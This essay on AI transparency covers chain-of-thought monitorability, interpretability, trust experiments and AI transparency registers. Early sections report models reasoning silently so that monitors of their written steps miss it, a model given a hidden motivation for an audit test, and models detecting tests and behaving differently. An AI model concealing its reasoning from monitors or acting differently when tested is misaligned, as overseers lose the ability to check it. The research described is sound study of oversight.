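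These figures describe models that are now old. The test was also hard on them, because a model can use a remark about a professor without working through any steps, so it doesn't need to write about the remark. In 2025, the evaluator METR repeated the experiment with hints that a model could use only by working through several steps, and the models almost always wrote the steps down. Written reasoning therefore seemed to be a good guide to how a model reached its answer only when the task was too hard to do without it.

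Safety researchers read a model's written reasoning for roughly the same reason. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They called the method imperfect, like every other known form of oversight, and warned that it could be fragile.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

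Evidence from late 2026 suggests that concern about relying on models' written reasoning is justified. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined two abilities that make this reasoning less informative: solving problems without writing out any steps, and controlling what the written steps contain. Models that predict text better after their initial training are also better at reasoning without writing it down, and some changes to a network's design also improve this ability. Later training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, can increase a model's control over what it writes.

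In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' limited control over their written reasoning as reassuring. The November study by Wang and colleagues is more pessimistic. Its two measures are imperfect, as they acknowledge, because a model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning in practice. But they conclude that as developers make models more capable, the models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning, which would also make that reasoning a worse explanation.

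Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view from its own tests of models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

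*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models had solved this way would take the student about 6 minutes.

This weakens the defence based on METR's experiment. A model has to write out only the reasoning it cannot do silently, and models can do more and more of it silently. Nobody has shown that the figure, which comes from mathematics problems, also applies to benefit claims. If it did, a model could weigh a typical claimant's file without writing anything, and any reasons it then wrote would be added to the decision rather than record how it was made.

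When a model's reasoning has become less useful to monitors, developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded three such models for reasoning that carries information about their own output, and the reasoning of all three became more useful to monitors. The reward does not guarantee faithfulness, however, because text can predict an answer well without describing how the model arrived at it.

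### Reading the network instead of its text

If what a model writes is unreliable, researchers can study its internal workings. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens in a network from its activations, the numbers it computes between reading a question and answering. For years the most ambitious aim was to break a network into understandable parts and describe how they combine to produce its behaviour, and fully succeeding would have solved the black-box problem.

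Two leading groups have moved away from trying to explain a model's mechanisms in full, which has proved difficult. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic towards work that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. Understanding at least some of what happens inside models has meanwhile become more urgent, because more of what they do never appears in their written reasoning.

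Lindsey is more positive about translating internal activity into text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such method, which trains two copies of a model. The first copy describes a list of the model's activations in words. The second sees only the words and tries to reconstruct the original numbers. The description scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original, and both copies train on that score.

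To test whether this helps investigators, Anthropic gave a small model a hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor with the new tool identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the data that had implanted it. With other tools, the auditor succeeded in less than 3% of attempts.

The descriptions can also be false. Some mentioned phrases that were not in the text the model had read, which is easy to catch. An invented claim about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch, because there is no original to compare it with. The reconstruction score does not rule out such errors. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions.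 Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements, and tries to confirm what it finds by other means. According to Lindsey, tools of this kind already support monitors that Anthropic uses, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Some researchers are more hopeful about the original aim. A common reason for pessimism was that single neurons, the small units that make up a network, seemed to do several unrelated jobs at once. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to the output and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron makes the same contribution, the name "John", for both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. In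 *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the research company Goodfire proposes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models.

Even an accurate description of individual neurons falls far short of explaining why a system made a decision. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. A decision about a housing claim would draw on many facts, and someone would still have to summarize the activity of all the neurons involved in a letter without distorting it.

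A further obstacle for policy is that an agency using a company's language model over the internet normally sees only the model's text output. Unlike the provider, it cannot examine the activations, even though it owes the claimant an explanation. Anthropic's method also requires a lot of computation, since it generates hundreds of fragments of text for every list of activations it describes.

### The transparency demands that survive

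These results are mainly a problem for explanation, one of the four kinds of transparency in the principles documents. The other three (notice, documentation and organisational disclosure) do not depend on LIME, Shapley values or a model's written reasoning.

Documentation has a weakness when it covers language models. Using its translation method, Anthropic found signs that Claude identified the interaction as a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even accurate records of its test results can mislead deployers. The fraud model only turns a form into a number, so it has no comparable way to recognise a test.

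Organisational disclosure could also cover models' ability to reason silently. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) asks every leading developer to follow OpenAI in publishing how this ability grows as its models get better at predicting text. In *Suspicious Minds*, published in Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that developers should not gain capability at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. Published measurements would at least show when that was happening.

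Some explanations can still be accurate. A caseworker can give her own reasons for suspending a payment, a bank that uses a points score can show how the points add up, and a company can offer a counterfactual that it has checked by rerunning the model. But an organisation usually cannot promise a short and faithful account of why an opaque model gave a particular output. The EU guidelines and the OECD's principle leave room for it to admit this. The EU court's ruling leaves less room to do so, but it sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful, so a company that has to send an explanation has an incentive to settle for one that is only plausible.

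### How to test whether an explanation is faithful

An auditor can test whether an explanation is faithful without understanding how the model works. If it is faithful, changing a factor it names should change the output, and changing a factor it rules out should not. Anthropic's hint experiment used this test.

Suppose the agency has sent 500 letters saying that a shared bank account raised the claimant's score above 80. An auditor reruns each claim with an unshared account. If 480 scores fall below 80, most of the letters are right about the account. If only 60 do, most of the claimants would have scored above 80 without the shared account. The auditor then changes facts the letters left out, such as whether the claimant is a single parent. If many scores fall, the letters omitted an important factor.

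The auditor's changes to the inputs have to be realistic, or they will show only how the model scores people who could not exist. The auditor also has to change inputs in combination. If a shared account and a recent change of address would each be enough to push a claim's score above 80, removing only one leaves the claim flagged, and a careless auditor would conclude that neither mattered. Someone who did not produce the explanations should choose the changes, because Slack's disguised model would pass any test that used only the artificial copies it had been trained to recognise.

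Auditors can test an explanation method by building a model that relies on a known rule, as Slack and colleagues did with race and Anthropic did with a hidden motivation, and measuring how often the method finds that rule. The method should do clearly better than a guess based on which factors usually matter. To apply the same idea to a language model that assesses claims, auditors need only pairs of files that differ in one detail, such as whether the claimant's name sounds foreign. If the recommendation changes with the name but the written reasons mention only payslips, they are not faithful.

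A good result applies to only one version of a model, so the test has to be repeated after retraining. The result is also an average, so if 480 of 500 letters are correct, twenty people still receive a reason that did not decide their case. The agency should therefore run the test on each claimant's file before it posts the letter.

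## Whether transparency helps people trust the right systems

An accurate explanation of a score may not help a caseworker tell whether the score is right. Policy texts rarely address this because they tend to combine three claims: that transparency makes people trust AI more, that it makes them use AI more, and that it gives them good grounds for their trust. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a reassuring leaflet could raise claimants' trust in the fraud model without giving them any evidence about it. Caseworkers may use a model they distrust because their manager insists, and a published error rate may give everyone good grounds to trust the model less.

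The claims also concern different people. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) distinguishes a system's users from its "subjects", the people its outputs affect. A caseworker using a model can often ignore a score she distrusts. The claimant being scored cannot opt out, so her trust does not affect how much the agency uses the model.

### O'Neill's case for well-placed trust

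The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC that trust is valuable only when people place it in those who deserve it. The aim, in her view, should be to trust only the trustworthy, rather than to trust more. Investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, would have lost less if they had trusted him less. To decide whom to trust, people need evidence that someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

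She also doubts that transparency supplies this evidence by itself. Publishing information ends secrecy but does not prevent deception, and a large volume of documents can make deception harder to spot. Information helps people place trust well only if they can assess it, such as by checking it against another source or questioning the person who provided it.

In O'Neill's view, a transparency measure works if it raises trust in good systems and lowers it in bad ones. A rise in average trust is not enough, since it could come from people trusting bad systems more. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, draw on a similar distinction. "Trust enforcement" uses selected information to get people to trust a system, while "trust empowerment" gives them all the relevant information and lets them decide.

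### An adviser who is right in 80 of 100 cases

Suppose a model advises a caseworker on whether each of 100 claims contains an error, and it is right about 80 of them. She follows its advice 70% of the time without explanations and 90% of the time with them, whether the advice is right or wrong. There are only two possible answers, so she decides correctly when she follows right advice or rejects wrong advice.

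| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 62 |
| Explanation that persuades | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74 |
| Explanation that helps her judge | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 |

The persuasive explanation leads her to accept right advice in 16 more cases and wrong advice in 4 more. Her decisions improve, but she is no better at telling right advice from wrong, and she would have made even more correct decisions, 80, by following the model every time. If the model had been right in only 40 cases, the same explanation would have led her to accept right advice in 8 more cases and wrong advice in 12 more, reducing her correct decisions from 46 to 42.

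The explanation in the last row makes her more sceptical when the model is wrong. That is the only row in which she does better than the model alone, and this improvement is the usual reason for keeping a person involved. Researchers must therefore measure people's responses to right and wrong advice separately to find out which kind of explanation they have.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists with more trust in the AI relied more on its correct advice but were worse at resisting its incorrect advice.

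### Readable models and apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the first, 1,250 participants estimated prices for apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone who had a model saw the same predictions for the same apartments. The models differed only in whether they used two facts about each apartment or eight, and whether participants could see the formula.

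People who saw the formula of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict. They also rated their confidence in the model about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people with the opaque eight-fact model did, but they followed its predictions no more closely. When the researchers repeated the experiment with cheaper apartments and 750 new participants, the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

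One test apartment had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. Participants who saw the formula could have spotted the problem, but they corrected the estimate less than those who saw a black box. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had overwhelmed them. In the fourth experiment, the difference almost disappeared when the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual.

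This result is evidence against assuming that a busy caseworker will catch a model's mistakes just because she can see its formula. It does not refute Rudin's case for readable models. The participants were ordinary people making quick estimates, while the researchers who found the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data were specialists examining a model before anyone used it.

### Explanations and wrong advice

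Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with AI help, but the AI alone scored 87%. Anything that made participants follow the AI's advice more often would have improved their results.

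Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and how confident it was reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly change accuracy on the beer reviews or significantly improve it on the other two tasks.

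On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations helped people somewhat even when the AI was wrong. Explanations written by a person did no better overall than computer-generated ones, so flaws in the computer-generated explanations don't fully account for the problem.

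When language models explain an answer, they usually give a paragraph of supporting facts. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of such explanations on 308 Americans. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta gave either a bare answer or one with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

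| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column averages people's accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong. The figures are low because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.)

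Explanations made people agree more with answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, even though people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. But people agreed less with wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent.

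A model's written reasoning can also mislead people. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that showing users this reasoning, or a summary of it, could make wrong answers harder to detect. The paper suggests that the text may persuade people because it resembles the steps of a human expert.

People may defer to AI even without an explanation. In five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to AI advice almost stopped people from admitting they did not know an answer. The advice was usually wrong, yet they became more confident. Rewards for accuracy made them more careful, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without AI.

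### When explanations help people judge

The review *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* notes that explanations have reduced over-reliance in some settings, and explains that people check advice when checking takes less effort than solving the problem themselves and the result matters to them. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues demonstrated this with mazes. A highlighted route is easy to check, because anyone can see whether it runs through a wall. A list of the factors behind a fraud score does not let a caseworker check whether the claim is fraudulent in the same way, but a link to a payslip that contradicts the claim would.

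Showing people an AI's confidence as a number can also help. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that this significantly improved people's ability to rely on the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong, while written explanations made little difference. The number has to be accurate for this to work, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's confidence figures before showing them to anyone.

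Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied why explanations have mixed effects. They asked 200 people to decide whether used cars were worth more than $15,000, then showed them an AI's answer. About half of the participants also saw Shapley values. People who found the AI more transparent were more likely to correct their own mistakes by following it, but also more likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The two associations were almost equally strong (0.174 and 0.173, in standardised units), a result that closely resembles the numerical case above.

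The second figure combines two opposite associations. Finding the AI transparent was directly associated with fewer bad changes of mind. But people who found it transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the decision, and both attitudes were associated with more bad changes. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the attitudes, so they cannot be sure the attitudes caused the errors.

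### Average effects across many studies

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on tasks with a fixed set of answers. People who received AI advice with explanations outperformed people who worked alone by 0.52 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 70th percentile of those working alone. Compared with people who received the same kind of advice without explanations, the gain was only 0.09 standard deviations, enough to reach about the 54th percentile, so most of the benefit came from the advice.

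Even 0.09 may be too high, because the gain was only 0.05 and not statistically significant in the most carefully conducted studies, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk of bias. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Counterfactual explanations, the kind that the EU's court suggested for CK's phone contract, had an average effect of −0.02. But these studies measured whether explanations help people make decisions, while CK needed an explanation to challenge a decision that had already been made.

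Explanations raise trust a little. Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, so one accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Most of the studies measured trust by questionnaire. Results among doctors are mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* reviewed ten studies and found that explanations increased trust in five, while in two others trust rose in some cases and fell in others.

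The experiments provide some evidence that explanations raise trust, and they show that explanations often make people follow advice more. They provide much less evidence that explanations help people decide when to follow it.

### People who admit to using AI

Disclosing AI use can lower trust. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, comparing trust in people and firms that disclosed using AI with trust in those that did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Saying that a person had reviewed the output, or that AI had only proofread it, did not prevent the drop.

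According to the abstract of Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma*, people who disclose using AI are trusted less because others see AI use as a less legitimate way to do the job. The drop in trust was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it still occurred, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use.

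The possible objection that notice duties punish honesty is a better argument against voluntary disclosure than against a legal duty. When disclosure is voluntary, a designer who admits to using AI loses clients to one who stays silent. A duty that authorities enforce applies to both designers. Disclosing AI use would still put clients off, but staying silent would no longer be a safe way to keep them.

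Defenders of notice can say that the drop in trust shows that notice works. The students cared who graded their essays. Those who did not know were trusting the professor partly by mistake, and that trust would last only until someone ran an AI detector.

These experiments can't settle the matter for either side, because they measured trust and not the quality of the work. Suppose one professor checks every AI grade and another checks none. A good notice would lower students' trust in the careless professor much more. A notice that lowered trust in both by 16% would be the reverse of the numerical case, making students more suspicious but no better at telling the two professors apart. Trust fell even when people said a human had checked the output, which suggests that a bare notice may work this way. Students could judge better if they also knew how often the AI's grades matched those of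 a second human marker.

The results also apply only partly to the EU's Article 50 duties, which do not cover a professor's grading. In an article for the University of Arizona, the researchers write that it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI use becomes more common.

### What different groups want to be told

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) asked 400 people what they want to know about generative AI. Of these, 250 were ordinary users, 94 build AI products and 56 work on AI policy. All three groups cared most about whether they could trust the output to be accurate and whether the system protected their privacy.

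The groups differed on the details. Users rated sources and citations more highly than the other groups did. Policymakers gave more weight to training data, effects on society and independent audits. Builders were more likely than users to want to understand how a system works. Preferences also depended on the task. Only 12% of users put a statement of the system's limits among their top three choices for a low-stakes question, but 44% did for a question about health.

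Just 28% of users said that current practices met their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. This is partly because companies put much of their information in technical documents called model cards, which 76% of builders but only 32% of users knew about. Users also reported a particularly large gap between how much they valued knowing an AI's confidence and how often they could find this information.

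Users wanted sources and confidence figures, the two additions that helped people in the experiments tell right answers from wrong ones. They also wanted explanations in plain language, which the experiments support less. The survey asked people who choose to use AI, most of them recruited online. It had no separate group for people whom an AI system helps to judge, such as the benefits claimant, and this is an important omission.

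### Trust in AI by country

Surveys find that trust in AI differs widely between countries. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. According to UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*, a separate 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman found that 32% of Americans trusted AI. The figure for China was 72%.

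These numbers are poor evidence of how trustworthy the systems are. Chinese AI would have to be far better than American AI to justify a 40-point gap, but by most measures the best American models are ahead. Few respondents can check a system's error rate. The surveys ask about AI in general, so a respondent may be thinking of a chatbot, a driverless car or a film. Answers may also reflect hopes for the economy or confidence in the government.

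The surveys also do not show that people need to trust AI before they use it. In the Melbourne study, 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. A government may therefore be able to increase AI use without increasing people's trust in AI or making AI trustworthy.

### Contestation and accountability

Defenders of transparency can accept all of this and reply that trust is not the best reason for transparency. Knowing the reasons for a decision helps people challenge it, and records help regulators find out who was at fault, even if everyone trusts the system less. If the claimant learns that the model counted her neighbour's salary as hers, she will rightly trust the agency less.

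Accountability can also make a system more trustworthy because, as Knowles and colleagues note, people tend to behave better when they expect to answer for what they do. If an agency knows an auditor will compare how its model treats single mothers and other claimants, it has a reason to fix the model before the audit. Claimants would benefit even if they never heard of the audit. One participant in Smith and colleagues' focus group asked about AI companies, "Who is going to hold them responsible?"

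This reply justifies faithful explanations, but not merely plausible ones. Even faithful explanations may weaken accountability inside the agency if caseworkers respond like Matschak and colleagues' participants, who held the AI more responsible when they found it transparent. The agency might do better to give caseworkers the model's error rate and the documents behind each flag, and to reserve explanations of the score for claimants and auditors who want to dispute it.

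## Whether disclosure duties produce useful information

Outsiders can use an agency's records to hold it to account only if they can obtain and understand them. Governments have therefore ordered many organisations to publish information about their AI, and researchers have begun to study the results. They have found that some documents were missing, some forms were half empty, and some statements were written in a way that few members of the public could follow. But the disclosures have also revealed facts that outsiders could hardly have learned any other way.

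### The case for publication and its critics

Supporters of disclosure argue that it lets outsiders compare, criticise and regulate organisations that would otherwise not have to answer to them. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) call transparency about AI companies an essential public good, needed to govern the companies, reduce harm and promote competition. A hospital can compare two models' published error rates before buying one. Legislators can see which facts no company discloses voluntarily and require companies to publish them.

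In 2018 Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford published the best-known criticism of this ideal, "Seeing without knowing". They argued that advocates assume people who can see inside a system will understand it, and people who understand it can change it. Both assumptions can be wrong. A claimant could read the fraud model's code and learn nothing from it, or she could learn that the model treats single mothers unfairly and find that no authority will act.

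In 2021, the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute made a more political objection to what she called "transparency washing". She argued that technology companies welcome demands for transparency because they can meet them without changing their business, and that public debate then shifts from how much power a company has to how many reports it publishes. This resembles the complaint about ethics washing, except that a company could fully comply with a binding disclosure law and still avoid reform.

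Neither criticism supports secrecy. Even a regulator with strong powers needs information to use them well, and Ananny and Crawford wanted fuller accountability, not less disclosure. Their argument does count against treating publication as an end in itself. The remaining dispute is largely factual. It concerns whether published information reaches someone able to use it, and whether that person can act on it.

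### One hundred questions for AI companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running attempt to measure what AI companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and its flagship model, and award one point for each sufficient disclosure. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions cover the data, labour and computing power used to build the model. Thirty cover the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 cover its use and effects after release.

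The team contacted 23 companies in 2025. Seven submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public sources. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then dispute its result, and scores rose by almost ten points on average at this stage.

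| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from all the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, public documents for six |

The 2025 scores ranged from 14, for xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, to 95 for IBM. The scores measure what companies disclose, not how they behave. A company earns the point on data workers by stating their pay, location and protections, however poor these are. IBM's lead over Anthropic, which scored 46, does not mean IBM's models are safer.

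### Why the average fell

The two averages, 58 and 41, come from different tests, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that transparency collapsed. Only nine questions stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and rewrote, split or merged older questions to produce the other 36. They also made some of the older questions harder. Previously, a company could earn a point with a vague description of its model's capabilities, such as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had deliberately trained the model to have.

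The set of companies in the index also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered for the first time and scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, more than eight points higher.

Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team approached in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The drop matters because much of the improvement in 2024 came from the reports, in which companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 questions each.

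Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while the other four lost fewer than ten each. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, improved. These changes reflect both reduced disclosure and harder questions, so specific documents are better evidence of what companies disclosed than the scores are. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and that Google published its documentation for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers complained. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but did not do so in 2025.

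The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. *What Carries Forward* (October 2026) still took its 24 questions from that edition to study what developers disclose about the initial training of 41 models or groups of models.

### What companies choose to reveal

Companies mostly disclose what helps them sell or protects them in court. All 13 companies publish terms of use and a log of changes to their models, and 12 publish tests of what their models can do. Only four published an evaluation of the model's risks when they released it. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a buyer cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers. Ten gave none of the main facts about the environmental impact of building their models.

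Wan and colleagues infer from the wide range of scores that secrecy is mostly a choice. IBM earned every point on training data and computing power, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The inference is fair for companies of similar size and ambition, but IBM also had less to protect. It put the total cost of one of its models at about $10 million, far less than the leading laboratories spend. The researchers also found that the developers thought to use the most computing power were the most secretive about it.

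The index also provides some of the best evidence for advocates of disclosure duties. An earlier review found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the US government that they would protect their models from theft had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their security measures, some because the researchers had asked. But published facts can be hard to find. An AI agent that the team used to search for information on six companies found relevant material that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 questions per company, and an ordinary customer would presumably miss far more.

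### Australia's transparency statements

Since 2024 Australian government policy has required most federal agencies to publish a statement about their use of AI. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, searched the websites of 173 agencies in November 2025, leaving out defence and intelligence bodies. They found statements from 101 agencies and none from the other 72, about 42%.

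The statements were short, with a median of 498 words, but hard to read. The typical statement requires some university education, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. A language model also checked each statement against the government's own plain-language guidance, and none passed the test for simple words. A human expert's ratings of ten statements agreed substantially with the model's. Other documents from the same agencies did only slightly better, so the problem seems to be with official writing in general.

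All 101 statements discussed compliance with regulations, but only 74% discussed how AI affected the public and 41% defined AI. Many agencies promised that a person makes the final decision. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, wrote that it does not use AI to process claims. But the statements generally do not explain how staff review a system's output or how often they overrule it, so readers cannot tell whether staff review recommendations carefully or approve them all.

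Definitions also leave out some important systems. The Australian Taxation Office, for example, does not count analysis based on fixed rules as AI. Pan and colleagues point out that an agency could learn a pattern from data, turn it into a fixed rule and so avoid reporting it, although any bias in the data would remain. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple income averaging to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Under a definition like the tax office's, an agency would not have to report such a scheme.

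### Canada's register

Canada published its first register of federal AI systems in November 2025, with 409 entries from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines the information in each entry about the technology, the organisation around it and the judgement that staff exercise.

The register gave outsiders some useful facts. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, not the public. Microsoft supplied 46 systems, more than any other company, which matters to a government that wants to depend less on foreign technology. Without the register, a researcher would have had to get these facts from dozens of departments one at a time.

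The entries contain much less about how people use the systems. They rarely describe staff training, and many don't mention possible errors. About a quarter don't specify what data the system uses. The border agency's entry for a tool that flags high-risk travellers shows that the tool draws on 28 banks of personal information, but includes almost nothing about how officers check a match. A traveller whom the tool had confused with someone else would learn from the entry that the tool exists, but not how to correct the mistake.

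Das and colleagues also looked for Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa applications, but did not find it under that name. The immigration department has described Chinook as a spreadsheet-based tool without AI, which may explain the omission. Applicants and their lawyers have still worried about it for years. As in Australia, people want to know about automation that affects their case, whether or not officials classify it as AI.

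Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". Their reading is interpretive, and they chose a framework focused on human judgement, so they were likely to notice its absence. The register is also in its first edition and may improve. But it leaves out information that someone would need to challenge a decision, which supports Ananny and Crawford's distinction between seeing a system and being able to act on what one sees.

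### Registers in other countries, including Britain

Canada's omissions are common. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) draws on 8,368 records covering 72 countries and sorts the information that registers request into 23 fields. Every register named the system and the organisation responsible for it. By the paper's count, only the American inventory had a field for appeals, and fields for risks, legal basis and outside evaluation each appeared in only two registers.

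Longer forms did not reliably produce more information. The American inventory has 21 of the 23 fields, but agencies filled in only 55% of them on average. Argentina's has five, and officials completed them all. Neither a large number of fields nor a high completion rate guarantees that citizens are well informed.

Das and Guha also compared national registers with international lists for the same countries. They generated 490 possible matches by computer, checked them by hand and confirmed 81. The Dutch register had 1,507 records and a European list had 168 Dutch ones, but only nine appeared in both. Differences in names and dates will have hidden some matches. Even so, a register cannot be relied on as a complete count of the AI a government uses.

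Britain has the same problem, though its system is more careful. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021, is a template for describing tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Central departments have had to use it since 2024. A parliamentary committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. Das and Guha found 133 in mid-2026, with almost every field they examined filled in, but only six of those records matched any of the 135 British records on the European list.

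The British template also asks about staff training, risks and how people can appeal, so Das and Guha's count seems to understate what the template covers. If the benefits agency were British and completed the template properly, the claimant could learn what the fraud model does, how caseworkers use it and where to complain. Of these registers, the British one comes closest to what she needs, provided the agency has published a record.

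### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 goes further than a register. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for differences by race and sex. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found that 18 employers (about 5%) had posted an audit and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice. Surveys suggest that hiring software is common, so these low numbers look like widespread noncompliance.

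The researchers could not draw that conclusion, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including those reached by a person. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties. Each employer judges whether the law covers its use of the tool, and outsiders cannot see how it weighs the score.

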